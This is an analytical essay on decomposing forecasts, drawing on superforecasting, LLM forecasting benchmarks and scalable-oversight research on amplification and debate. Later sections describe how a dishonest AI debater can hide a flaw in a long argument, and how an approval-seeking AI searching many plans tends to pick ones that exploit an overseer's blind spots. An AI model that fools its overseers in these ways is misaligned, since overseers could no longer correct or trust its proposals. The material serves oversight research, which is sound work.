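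In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), Carlsmith published superforecasters' answers on the same argument. Their estimates of the overall risk were much lower than his. The product of the group's median answers to the premises can differ from its median direct answer, even if every forecaster is perfectly consistent. For example, suppose one forecaster gives two premises 90% and 10%, another gives them 10% and 90%, and a third gives both 50%. Their direct answers, if consistent, would be 9%, 9% and 25%, with a median of 9%. The median answer to each premise is 50%, so multiplying the medians gives 25%.

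A fair check therefore compares each person's product with their direct answer. If someone's premises imply 0.5% but she directly says 2%, she has made a mistake or believes in routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out. Asking her which it is might improve her forecast.

### All tasks or all occupations

Surveys of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts contain a larger inconsistency. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others, chosen at random, estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first.

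*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of researchers from late 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047, and the same chance of machines doing every occupation by 2116. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 and 2164. Progress since 2023 may have changed what the same researchers would say. The 69-year gap between the two 2023 dates is what matters here, and it is much larger than the 13-year change in the forecast for every task since 2022.

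Unpacking may explain part of the gap. People who received the question about occupations began by considering particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Thinking about a surgeon brings to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. The two questions also differ in wording, and respondents may have wondered whether people would allow machines to do certain jobs, even though both questions were about what machines could do.

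Whatever the cause, an organizer who had asked only about occupations would have reported that researchers expected this to take about a century, while one who had asked only about tasks would have reported a few decades. The large sample, about 2,800 respondents, does not resolve this discrepancy.

### Connecting 2100 to 2030

Some researchers have tried to get evidence sooner by linking a distant outcome to events that resolve within a few years. Tegan McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute describe one method in *Conditional Trees* (2024). An expert names events that would change her mind about the distant question, then says how likely each event is and what she would believe about the question if the event did or did not happen. This is a conditional decomposition, but it is meant to find informative short-run questions rather than to improve the estimate for 2100.

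Suppose a forecaster gives some catastrophe a 2% chance by 2100. She thinks that a particular warning sign has a 25% chance of appearing by 2030. If it appears, she will raise her estimate to 5%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 1%. Her numbers are consistent, because

0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%

A forecaster would learn very little from a warning sign that only moved her estimate from 2% to 2.1%. She would also learn little from one that is almost certain to appear, since she has already taken it into account.

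McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and collected 75 questions about AI risk. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts, which the researchers used to calculate how much the answer to each question would be expected to change the estimated probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. On average, tree questions resolving in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites.

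"Informative" here means that the superforecasters expected the events to change their minds, and they may be wrong about what the events would show. In 2030, researchers can score the 25% and see whether the forecaster moves to 5% or 1%. They still won't be able to check the 5%, which depends on the next 70 years.

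## Language models that forecast by answering subquestions

A person who guesses that a bill has a 30% chance of passing can't forget that number when they then estimate the chance from its parts. Many experiments therefore give the two methods to different people, who may differ in knowledge and effort. Researchers can test both methods on the same language model. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, developers can wipe a forecasting bot's memory, give it a snapshot of past data and rerun the same question with different instructions. They can also repeat each version many times to see how much the answers vary by chance.

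All runs of one model share its mistakes, so running it 100 times is not like asking 100 people. A good test therefore needs many questions as well as many runs. The answers must also be absent from the model's training data, so researchers use questions that resolve after those data end. This limits most tests to a horizon of weeks or months. To test a 25-year forecast against a known outcome in the same way, they would need a model trained on nothing written since 2001.

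### How the models compare with people

By 2026 the best forecasting systems were close to the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. This result does not prove that the two teams were equally good, and four of the professionals ranked above every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of ten, trailing the professionals by 12 points.

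The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports similar results on another set of questions. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in a single round in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasting, but the Forecasting Research Institute gives the same caveat and planned a new round for fall 2026.

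The top system on ForecastBench, built by Cassi AI, generates subquestions and search queries, retrieves recent information, and combines forecasts from several models. As with the superforecasters, its success doesn't show how much the subquestions contribute.

### Forecasting subquestions without seeing the main question

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, compared forecasts made with and without subquestions. They had built a system that writes forecasting questions, and used it to produce 1,499 questions about events between mid-October and the end of December 2025. They randomly chose 500 of these for the comparison, which worked as follows:

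1. An agent, meaning a language model that can take steps such as searching the web, wrote three to five subquestions for each main question. Its instructions allowed as few as one.
2. OpenAI's GPT-5 researched and forecast each subquestion without seeing the main question.
3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro read these forecasts and the research behind them, along with earlier research on the main question, and gave a final probability.

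For the forecasts without subquestions, Gemini 3 Pro had only the earlier research on the main question.

One of the 1,499 questions was whether the UK's Sentencing Bill would become law by the end of 2025. A hypothetical subquestion is whether the House of Lords would finish the bill's committee stage by the end of November. A forecaster who sees only that subquestion can't adjust the answer to fit a view about the year-end deadline. But the agent has to supply all the background and define every term, because the forecaster can't ask for clarification. GPT-5 also answered all the subquestions, so it may have made the same mistake in several of them even with the main question hidden.

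| | Without subquestions | With subquestions |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| 95% interval for the Brier score | 0.122 to 0.161 | 0.115 to 0.149 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Refinement (higher is better) | 0.091 | 0.083 |

The subquestions improved the Brier score by 0.009. For comparison, using Gemini 3 Pro instead of GPT-5 for the final forecast improved it by 0.015 on the full set of questions.

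The evidence that subquestions improve forecasts is weaker than Bosse and colleagues suggest when they call the improvement significant in their abstract. They drew 10,000 random samples from their results, a method called bootstrapping, and the forecasts with subquestions did better in 94.4% of them. This narrowly misses the usual 95% threshold, even for a one-sided test. If the true gain is 0.009, an experiment would need about 1,550 questions, roughly the whole set, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

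The comparison also gave the two methods unequal resources. The forecasts with subquestions used several extra rounds of research and forecasting, and most of that research took place two days later, when more news was available. Bosse and colleagues were testing whether extra effort improves forecasts on their questions, so they did not need to equalize effort between the methods. To isolate the effect of splitting, they would have had to use the same amount of computing on the main question, perhaps by researching it further or averaging several direct forecasts.

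Gemini 3 Pro made the final forecast by judgment rather than by formula. It was instructed to use the subquestion forecasts if they were helpful but not to anchor on them too much. It could therefore ignore a bad forecast, whereas a formula would have carried the error into the answer. The experiment shows at most that a forecaster does better after seeing forecasts of the parts, and does not test whether multiplying or adding them would work.

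### Better calibration but less refinement

Bosse and colleagues also divided the Brier score into components:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + base-rate term

*Refinement* measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't, which Wright and colleagues called resolution. The base-rate term depends only on how often the events happened, so it is the same for both methods.

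Subquestions reduced calibration error by 0.018 but also reduced refinement by 0.008. The whole improvement therefore came from probabilities that were closer to how often events happened, while the forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't.

A forecaster with a track record can often improve calibration without subquestions. If events she gives an 80% chance happen only 65% of the time, she can forecast 65% when she would have said 80%. With perfect corrections, the direct forecasts would have scored about 0.115 and the forecasts with subquestions about 0.124, reversing the result. But nobody could make perfect corrections in advance. The calculation also sorts 500 forecasts into ten groups, so chance could have a large effect on the scores. Without subquestions, the same model's calibration error was 0.013 on the full set, half its value on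 these 500.

The models in the study also gave probabilities that were too high on average, between 37% and 42% on the full set, when only 29% of the events happened. Anything that lowered the probabilities would probably have improved calibration, which may also explain the gain in niplav's test of GPT-4.

Forecasts of outcomes 30 years away have no track record to correct them with. A method that produces well-calibrated forecasts without one would be valuable even if it lost a little refinement. But these questions had to resolve within about ten weeks, and the calibration gain may not hold for longer-range forecasts.

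### Asking for the split in a single prompt

A simpler approach is to tell the model to split the question while answering it. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a control prompt that only asked for a probability, using four models from 2024 and 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. A second study tested 18 more prompts and added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini.

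The table shows how much each of seven prompts changed the Brier score. A negative number means the forecasts improved.

| Instruction | Change in Brier score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Split the forecast into time periods | −0.008 | No |
| Split the event ("Event Decomposition") | +0.007 | No |
| Make a Fermi estimate | +0.008 | No |
| Start from a base rate | −0.011 | No |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | No |
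| Update a starting probability with each new fact | +0.030 | Yes |
| Consider related events and give conditional odds (second study) | +0.023 | Yes |

None of the three prompts that split the question had a clear effect. The Fermi prompt was an instruction to identify the main components that influence the outcome, estimate each one and combine them. The 95% interval for its effect runs from a gain of about 0.002 to a loss of about 0.018, so a gain as large as the one Bosse and colleagues found from subquestions looks unlikely. The base-rate prompt did significantly better than the control in a simpler analysis that ignored differences between questions and models, but not in the main analysis.

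The two studies' results may differ because each subquestion led to new searches in the 2026 study but not in the 2025 one. The 2025 prompts contained no new facts, so a model that split the question had to estimate the parts from the same knowledge it would have used for the whole. This fits the argument that decomposition helped the superforecaster David Rogg mainly by making him look up how often attacks happened. But the 2026 study also used much stronger models. Those in the 2025 study had average Brier scores of 0.208 to 0.227, not much better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

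Splitting did not push the probabilities toward zero, which is what critics of multiplied forecasts would fear. The average forecast was 45.3% with the control prompt, 46.0% with event splitting, 45.6% with the Fermi prompt and 43.7% with time periods. But neither the Fermi prompt nor the time-period prompt included an instruction to list steps that must all succeed, so these results don't test the multiple-stage fallacy.

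The conditional-odds prompt, written by superforecasters, resembles a conditional decomposition but leaves out half of it. The model first gives odds for the main event, then lists two or three related statements and gives new odds assuming each is true. The prompt doesn't require it to estimate how likely those statements are, or what the odds would be if they were false. In the picnic example, this would be like estimating the chance of a picnic if it stays dry without estimating the chance of rain. The average forecast with this prompt was 50%, higher than any model's overall average in that study. Because the prompt omits these estimates, its poor result is evidence against an incomplete version of the method.

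Models may also be worse at the conditional judgments themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, describes a Forecasting Research Institute test from about a year earlier in which models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for the article expected gradual improvement but thought models were still behind top superforecasters. This is a second-hand account of older models. If it is right, breaking a forecast into conditional questions replaces one question with several that models answer less well.

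### Choosing useful subquestions

A good answer to an irrelevant subquestion is useless, so a model also has to choose relevant ones. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, a model had to propose a subquestion that would resolve within a particular 30-day window. A separate model then found when and how the subquestion resolved. Because the answer to a useful subquestion should move the market price, the researchers compared the average price in the 24 hours before it resolved with the average in the 24 hours after.

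Suppose the main question is whether the United States will have a recession within two years. Dai and colleagues suggest that a useful subquestion is whether investment in AI data centers will stop growing in the next six months. A subquestion about whether the economy will "show signs of weakness" scores zero because it is too vague to resolve.

Prices also move for other reasons, so the researchers compared the models with a baseline that picks a moment at random. Of the eight models, only Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 clearly beat the baseline, though by small margins. The best model scored 0.016 bits and the baseline scored 0.007. For a market that starts at 50%, these scores correspond to price moves of about seven and five percentage points.

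Ordinary movement in the market could therefore account for a little under half of the best model's score. Models' scores had a correlation of 0.90 with independent measures of their ability. Dai and colleagues also report that subquestions from the higher-scoring models improved other forecasters' predictions on average. *Conditional Trees* also looked for informative questions, but relied on superforecasters' own estimates of how much an event would change their minds. Dai and colleagues used evidence from the market instead, though only for questions that resolved quickly.

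In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast the same event many times and looked for factual questions on which the forecasts conflicted. They called these questions *cruxes*. They also had a model predict the cruxes in advance, then measured how much its predictions overlapped with the cruxes found in the forecasts.

The main test used 59 games in an American college basketball tournament, with nine forecasts per game. The model that predicted the cruxes could read all the scouting reports behind the forecasts. Reber and colleagues grouped questions that meant the same thing and found that 13.4% of the groups contained cruxes from both lists. Randomly shuffling the labels would have given 39.2%. On 15 Metaculus questions, the overlap was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% after shuffling.

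Before a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted that the forecasts would differ on whether free throws would be decisive. One point on which they actually differed was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game, which a forecaster could look up. This suggests making several holistic forecasts, comparing them, and then researching the points on which they differ. The cruxes from a single finished forecast matched the full list better than the predicted ones did, but reading one forecast was still not enough.

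These results do not show that the predicted subquestions were bad. If every forecaster assumes that an airline has plenty of cash, cash will not count as a crux in forecasting its bankruptcy, even though learning that the airline had run out would change every forecast. Reber and colleagues treated all cruxes as equally important and did not test whether settling them would change the forecasts. They also used small models to predict the subquestions. On the Metaculus questions, those models saw only the question text, while the forecasters had searched the web.

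### When a trained formula combines the parts

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, report a much larger gain from a decomposed forecast. A forecaster had to predict whether training a given AI model on a given dataset would significantly increase one kind of misbehavior, such as flattering or deceiving users. Further training on a narrow set of flawed examples can make a model misbehave more broadly.

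Their system used four signals:

- **Base rate:** how often that misbehavior had emerged in earlier training runs.
- **Coherence:** how deliberately and consistently the dataset pushes toward it, as scored by a language model.
- **Breadth:** the dataset's highest coherence score for any kind of misbehavior.
- **Prior tendency:** how often the model misbehaved in that way before the training.

A logistic regression, fitted to the results of earlier training runs, turned the signals into a probability:

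P(misbehavior increases) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

score = constant + weight 1 × base rate + weight 2 × coherence + weight 3 × breadth + weight 4 × prior tendency

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 426 cases whose models and datasets were not in its training data. They scored its forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case in which misbehavior increased gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5. The system scored 0.801, while the 17 leading language models that answered directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

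This comparison mixes the effect of splitting the question with the effect of training on past results. Chen and colleagues partly separated them by giving the same four signals to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which combined them without the trained formula. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranked riskier cases above safer ones, was 0.785, so nearly all of the improvement in ranking came from having the signals. Its probabilities were less accurate than the formula's, with a Brier score of 0.206 compared with 0.134 (lower is better). They were also less accurate than a constant forecast. Misbehavior increased in about 22% of the test cases, and giving every case a 22% chance would have scored about 0.17.

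Splitting the question doesn't explain all of the gain from the signals, because the models that answered directly had less information. They saw 100 training examples, while the agent that prepared the coherence scores could search all 1,000, and they did not know how often each kind of misbehavior had emerged in earlier runs. To measure the effect of splitting, Chen and colleagues would have needed to give GPT-5.6 Sol all of this information without organizing it into four signals. The formula also relied almost entirely on breadth, so the system's success may come mostly from finding one good predictor.

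The formula was fitted to cases with known outcomes, and its accuracy stopped improving at about 1,000 of them. Collecting that many is practical when each result is available soon after a training run, but nobody has 1,000 known outcomes for 50-year plans. Without them, an organizer could still collect the four signals but would have to combine them by judgment, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

### Ranges that are too narrow

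*LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) introduced FermiEval, a set of estimation problems, to test how well models estimate the uncertainty in their Fermi estimates. The models gave ranges that were meant to have a 99% chance of containing the answer, but only about 65% of the ranges did. People make similar mistakes, as the programming students in Connolly and Dean's experiments did.

If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and average zero, 65% coverage means the true spread is about 2.8 times the stated spread. A 99% interval that extends a factor of three above and below the estimate would need to extend a factor of about 20.

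Splitting an estimate doesn't remove this overconfidence. Suppose a model multiplies five parts, each with a range that is too narrow by this amount, and treats their errors as independent. If they are independent, the final 99% range will contain the truth only 65% of the time. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example, the range will contain the truth only about 41% of the time, because the model is too confident about each part and also overestimates how much the errors will cancel.

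Researchers can widen the ranges using questions whose answers they know. *LLMs are Overconfident* reports that one such method, conformal calibration, restored accurate coverage and halved the Winkler score, which penalizes ranges for being wide and for missing the truth. But the right correction depends on the questions. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A correction learned from almanac questions could therefore leave the ranges for 2080 much too narrow.

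## What the evidence implies for AI overseers that decompose their judgments

Most of the people in the earlier experiments knew the whole question when they estimated its parts. An amplified overseer's helpers may see only their own subquestions, and the overseer may not have time to check their work. A few experiments have tried this arrangement with people instead of AI models.

### Judges who see only one piece

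*Factored cognition* is the idea that people or models can solve complex problems by splitting them into self-contained pieces. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an early test from late 2018. In the test, 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone new. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The players solved four problems in a total of 48 hours of work. In one chain of 41 people, a wrong line of code remained at the end.

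This is weak evidence against splitting work. Fifteen of the problems had chains of five people or fewer, so each problem received at most 50 minutes of work. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare the chains with people working alone. The players could also read the whole problem if they had time.

In 2019, Ought, a nonprofit research organization, tested breaking a judgment into separate subquestions. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which a judge had to decide which of two experts was honestly answering a question about a music review, such as what the reviewer thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. Each question went to a new judge, who also had to choose between an honest and a dishonest answer. Ought could not show that the method worked reliably. One set of questions ran for more than two months without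 producing an answer, although 22 people had worked on its 42 subquestions.

Ought (2020) then tried a simpler design with claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews. About half the claims were true. An expert who had read the review supported each claim, true or false, with subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and said how likely it was to be valid, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

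| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations, one step per judge | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures are biased upward because Ought chose the cutoffs for passing a step after seeing the results. Three other cutoffs for the full arguments gave accuracies of 55%, 59% and 67%. Judges who saw only the claim had no evidence, so the improvement over the first row shows the value of evidence. Comparing the second and third rows comes closest to testing the effect of splitting, and Ought does not claim that they differ. The full arguments also took more than four times as many judgments. A fairer test would have included judges who read the whole review for the same total time.

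The mistakes are more informative than the averages. At one intermediate cutoff, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. Nothing showed that the politics caused the excitement, and the reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic view of history. The expert arguing against the claim could use only quotations, and no quotation could show that this link was missing.

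Ought had hoped to show that arguments with five levels would work better than those with two. But Ought (2020) reported in October that it had ended these experiments at the end of 2019 and had since built software for human forecasters.

### Predicting what an overseer would conclude

Iterated amplification also needs models that can predict what the overseer would conclude with help. An exploratory study tested something similar with people. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking claims in books, picked ten claims from a history of industrialization. One was that Britain's laws favored industry more than continental Europe's did. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a first estimate of its accuracy. Nineteen forecasters then predicted what she would say after about 45 minutes of research. She researched only eight of the claims, chosen at random,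 which gave the forecasters a reason to work on all ten.

Their average forecast was much closer to her verdicts than her first estimates were. It scored about −0.5 on a logarithmic scale, while her estimates scored about −4. That is roughly the difference between giving what actually happens a 70% probability and giving it 5%. A second group, recruited through an online work platform, did about as badly as her first estimates.

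The nineteen forecasters' time cost about 20% more than asking the judge directly. Before reaching her verdicts, she read their sources and factual notes, but not their opinions or numbers, and this may have pulled her toward their conclusions. The forecasters judged whole claims, so the study shows that helpers can predict a judge but doesn't test whether splitting a judgment into parts improves it. If she was wrong about British law, the forecaster who best predicted her verdict was wrong too. A model that learned to predict an overseer's views on a 50-year plan would likewise copy the overseer's mistakes.

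### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate* is another proposal for supervising AI, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human decides who is right. Barnes and Christiano tested it in *Debate update* on physics questions, with people in all the roles. The debaters split their arguments into steps, and the judge settled the dispute by examining a small part of the argument. This should favor the honest debater, who can direct the judge to the weakest step in the opponent's argument. But it fails when the honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong and cannot tell which step is wrong.

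Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could often construct such arguments. The debater picks a supporting claim that has about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that this claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each step in the same way. In a version that uses formal logic, each round doubles the number of steps, but exactly one step is always false. After seven rounds there are 128 steps, and a judge who checks ten at random has a 92% chance of finding nothing wrong.

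Honest arguments can look the same, because they may also be long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano had no solution to this *obfuscated arguments problem* and thought it might also limit iterated amplification. Barnes explained in a comment that the equivalent problem in amplification is a split containing questions the model cannot answer. People cannot always tell such a split from a good one without going through the whole tree of subquestions. But she also said that they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the hidden flaws.

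They also defend holistic judgment more broadly, arguing that an expert can often be justifiably 90% sure of an answer without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may sense that an approach is wrong long before she can say why. Overseers lose less by giving up this kind of judgment on 50-year plans, because nobody has seen hundreds of them succeed or fail.

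### Newer work on decomposed supervision

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. To win, the prover must identify a probability that is too high or too low and say which. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that it cannot find it either, the estimator can give many subclaims low probabilities, and the prover cannot show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

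Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest estimator wins on average with about as much computation as a dishonest prover uses. (They revised the paper in July 2026 to correct an error in the main theorem.) To win, an honest prover needs a *stable* argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. Many long-range forecasts would probably fail this requirement. In Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, modest changes to the premises moved the answer well above or below 5%. If an overseer had to decide whether the risk was below 4%, these rules might make it reject a correct argument.

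*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a case where AI agents research whether the next AI system is safe, and someone has to combine their findings into one probability. It argues that existing methods of decomposed supervision cannot do this properly, because the agents share weights and training data and their studies share assumptions.

Suppose each of ten safety tests has a 50% chance of missing a dangerous system. If the misses are independent, all ten tests miss it about one time in a thousand. But if there is also a 10% chance that a shared false assumption makes all ten fail, they all miss it about one time in ten. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how strongly the errors of AI agents are correlated. They also point out that many subquestions will still require difficult judgments. They think splitting is useful as long as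 people can judge each part more easily than the whole, and they consider it an open question whether that holds for this research.

Other recent methods don't require solving and combining every part. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), a critique of an answer is itself critiqued, so the dispute can follow one line of argument. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) divides supervision by expertise for tasks that are hard to split, and asks experts only to rule out wrong answers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, reports that evidence for supervising individual reasoning steps comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where a step can often be checked by itself. The review considers it too early to rank the methods for more open-ended work.

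None of this research appears to have tested judgments about outcomes years away. Bosse and colleagues found that subquestions modestly improved forecasts, but those forecasts resolved within about ten weeks.

### Where an overseer should do better than people

No one has run the almanac or business experiments on an amplified overseer, so we can only infer its likely strengths and weaknesses from how people performed in them.

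An overseer's helpers could look up the parts that are already known, such as the population of the United States, which the typical participant in one almanac experiment got badly wrong. They also don't get tired when breaking up an estimate requires thousands of judgments.

The overseer could also split the same question in many ways. For example, it could ask one helper how likely a project is to succeed and another, which hasn't seen the first question, how likely it is to fail, then check whether the answers add up to 100%. It can then combine the parts with a fixed formula, which is more consistent than Einhorn's pathologists were when they combined parts in their heads.

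Comparing direct and decomposed answers may also show when a model is guessing. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) tested this comparison on factual questions. On one set, four fairly small models were right 12% to 21% of the time when they answered directly and 36% to 45% of the time with one of the decomposed methods. On another set, the same method made almost no difference. As the title says, splitting a question does not supply missing knowledge, but it does help models say that they don't know. An overseer could give less weight to an estimate when the direct and decomposed answers differ. Agreement would be less informative, since both answers could come from the same false belief.

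Even if the helpers are good, a human overseer may not use them well. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes research in which human-AI teams answered questions better than humans or AI did alone, but reports that other studies found that the benefit depends heavily on the task.

### Where an overseer should do worse

Averaging more estimates helps much less when they all come from copies of one model. The five-part estimate in the earlier arithmetic had a typical error factor of 4.7. If twenty such estimates had independent errors, averaging their logarithms would reduce the factor to 1.4. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the factor would fall only to 3.1, and even a million estimates would reduce it only to 3.0. Using models from several companies might lower the correlation, though much of their training text would still be the same.

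An overseer also can't use outcomes to correct its helpers when the outcomes are decades away. Developers could train the helpers on questions that resolve sooner, such as how many people will ride a new train line next year, but this can improve the wrong skills. A helper trained only on short-run population projections would have improved mainly at estimating the starting population, which mattered much less in 30-year projections.

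Finally, a helper who sees only one part may not notice that another is missing. A helper who is asked what a tunnel costs per kilometer, for example, has no reason to mention that the budget omits replacing the trains. The overseer could show every helper the whole plan, but then helpers might adjust their answers to fit the verdict they expect. It could instead show the whole plan to a few helpers and ask them only what is missing. This might not be enough, because the judges in Ought's experiment were poor at noticing missing evidence even when they could see both the claim and its supposed support.

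### Comparing plans cancels some of the errors

An overseer choosing between two plans only has to judge which is better, and that can be much easier than estimating how good each one is.

Suppose a city is choosing between two transit systems, and the value of each depends on how many people will live there in 50 years. The overseer's error on that shared factor has a standard deviation of 0.8 in log10 units, a typical factor of 6. Each plan also has its own errors, from things like construction and route design, with a standard deviation of 0.3, a factor of 2. If all these errors are independent, then

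error in one plan's value = √(0.8² + 0.3²) = 0.85

error in the difference between the plans = √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42

The overseer's estimate of each plan's value is typically off by a factor of 7, but its estimate of the ratio between them is off by a factor of only 2.7. An error in the population estimate raises or lowers both values by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the ratio. If one plan is twice as good as the other, the overseer will prefer it 76% of the time. If each plan's value had a separate error of a factor of 7 (0.85 in log10 units), the overseer would prefer the better plan only 60% of the time.

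The overseer gets this benefit only if it uses the same population estimate for both plans. If it asks a new helper each time, and the helpers make independent errors, the estimated difference between the plans has an error of 1.2 instead of 0.42. Copies of one model would tend to make the same error for both plans, so those errors would tend to cancel in the comparison, even though similar errors compound within a single plan. A holistic judge who compares the plans side by side could get some of the same benefit, but a worksheet makes it easier to ensure that the shared assumptions match.

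Shared errors do not always cancel. If one plan brings its benefits in ten years and the other in fifty, expecting annual growth of 3% when the truth is 2% makes the later plan look about 1.5 times too good relative to the earlier one. A shared error can also change which plan looks better after subtracting costs. Suppose the overseer estimates that plan A will cost $6 billion and bring $10 billion in benefits, while plan B will cost $2 billion and bring $5 billion. Plan A looks better, with a net gain of $4 billion compared with $3 billion. But if an error in the shared factor has doubled both benefit estimates, plan A will actually lose $1 billion and plan B will gain $0.5 billion. If the choice is between one plan and doing nothing, the error cannot cancel because there is no second plan that shares it.

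### Searching for the best plan favors overestimated parts

An AI system that tries to please the overseer may consider thousands of plans and propose the one with the highest score. That plan will tend to be good, but the overseer will also tend to have overestimated it.

Suppose the plans' true values and the overseer's plan-specific errors both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale. The true values have a standard deviation of 0.2, a typical factor of 1.6, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. The shared error does not matter here because it changes every score equally. Under these assumptions, the highest-scoring plan compares with a typical plan as follows.

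| Plans considered | How much better it looks | How much better it is | Overestimated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 times | 1.5 times | 2.4 |
| 100 | 8 times | 1.9 times | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 15 times | 2.3 times | 6.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 57 times | 3.5 times | 16 |

When the number of plans rises from ten to a million, the true value of the chosen plan more than doubles, so the search is worthwhile. But the overestimate of that value grows faster. The overestimate matters whenever the overseer uses the score for more than ranking plans, for example to decide whether a plan's benefits justify a risk.

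A reviewer who checks the parts one at a time may miss the overestimate because each part's error is small. Suppose each plan has nine parts with independent errors of 0.1, which together produce the plan-specific error of 0.3. These errors average zero across all the plans, but in the best-scoring plan out of 1,000, each part is on average 23% too high, and multiplying nine such errors gives the factor of 6.4.

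The table also assumes that errors are unrelated to a plan's quality. Suppose ten of the 1,000 plans exploit a blind spot. Each is typically worth a tenth as much as an ordinary plan, but the overseer overrates it by an extra factor of 100. A plan picked at random would be one of these ten 1% of the time, while the highest-scoring plan would be one of them about 95% of the time. Similarly, Bowkis and colleagues expect that when developers train research agents to win human approval, the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

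A second opinion on the chosen plan helps if it comes from a team whose errors are unrelated to the first team's, because that team would have no tendency to overestimate the plan. But if the two teams' errors have a correlation of 0.8, as they might if both teams consist of copies of one model, the new estimate for a plan chosen as the best of 1,000 will still typically be 4.4 times too high.

Holistic scores have the same problem, and larger errors make it worse. With a plan-specific error of 0.6 instead of 0.3, the best-scoring of 1,000 plans is only 1.6 times as good as a typical one, and the overseer overestimates it by a factor of 70. If decomposition reduces plan-specific errors, it becomes more valuable when an AI system is searching for high scores, but adding many poorly judged parts creates more mistakes for the search to find.

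### The conditions one by one

The table lists the conditions under which splitting an estimate into parts helped people, or should have helped them according to the arithmetic. The second column is inference, since no experiment has tested how well an AI overseer judges distant consequences.

| Condition | Would the overseer meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The holistic estimate is very poor | Probably | Small errors about growth compound over decades, and few similar cases have known results. |
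| The parts are easier to estimate than the whole | Unknown | This is likely for construction costs, but demographers found birth and migration rates about as hard to forecast as total population. |
| The estimator can look up some of the parts | Partly | Helpers can find today's population and prices, but not those of 2080. |
| The parts' errors are mostly independent | Probably not | Copies of one model share errors, and one assumption can enter several parts. |
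| The errors do not all go the same way | Unknown, and no after a search | Picking the highest score favors plans whose parts are too high. |
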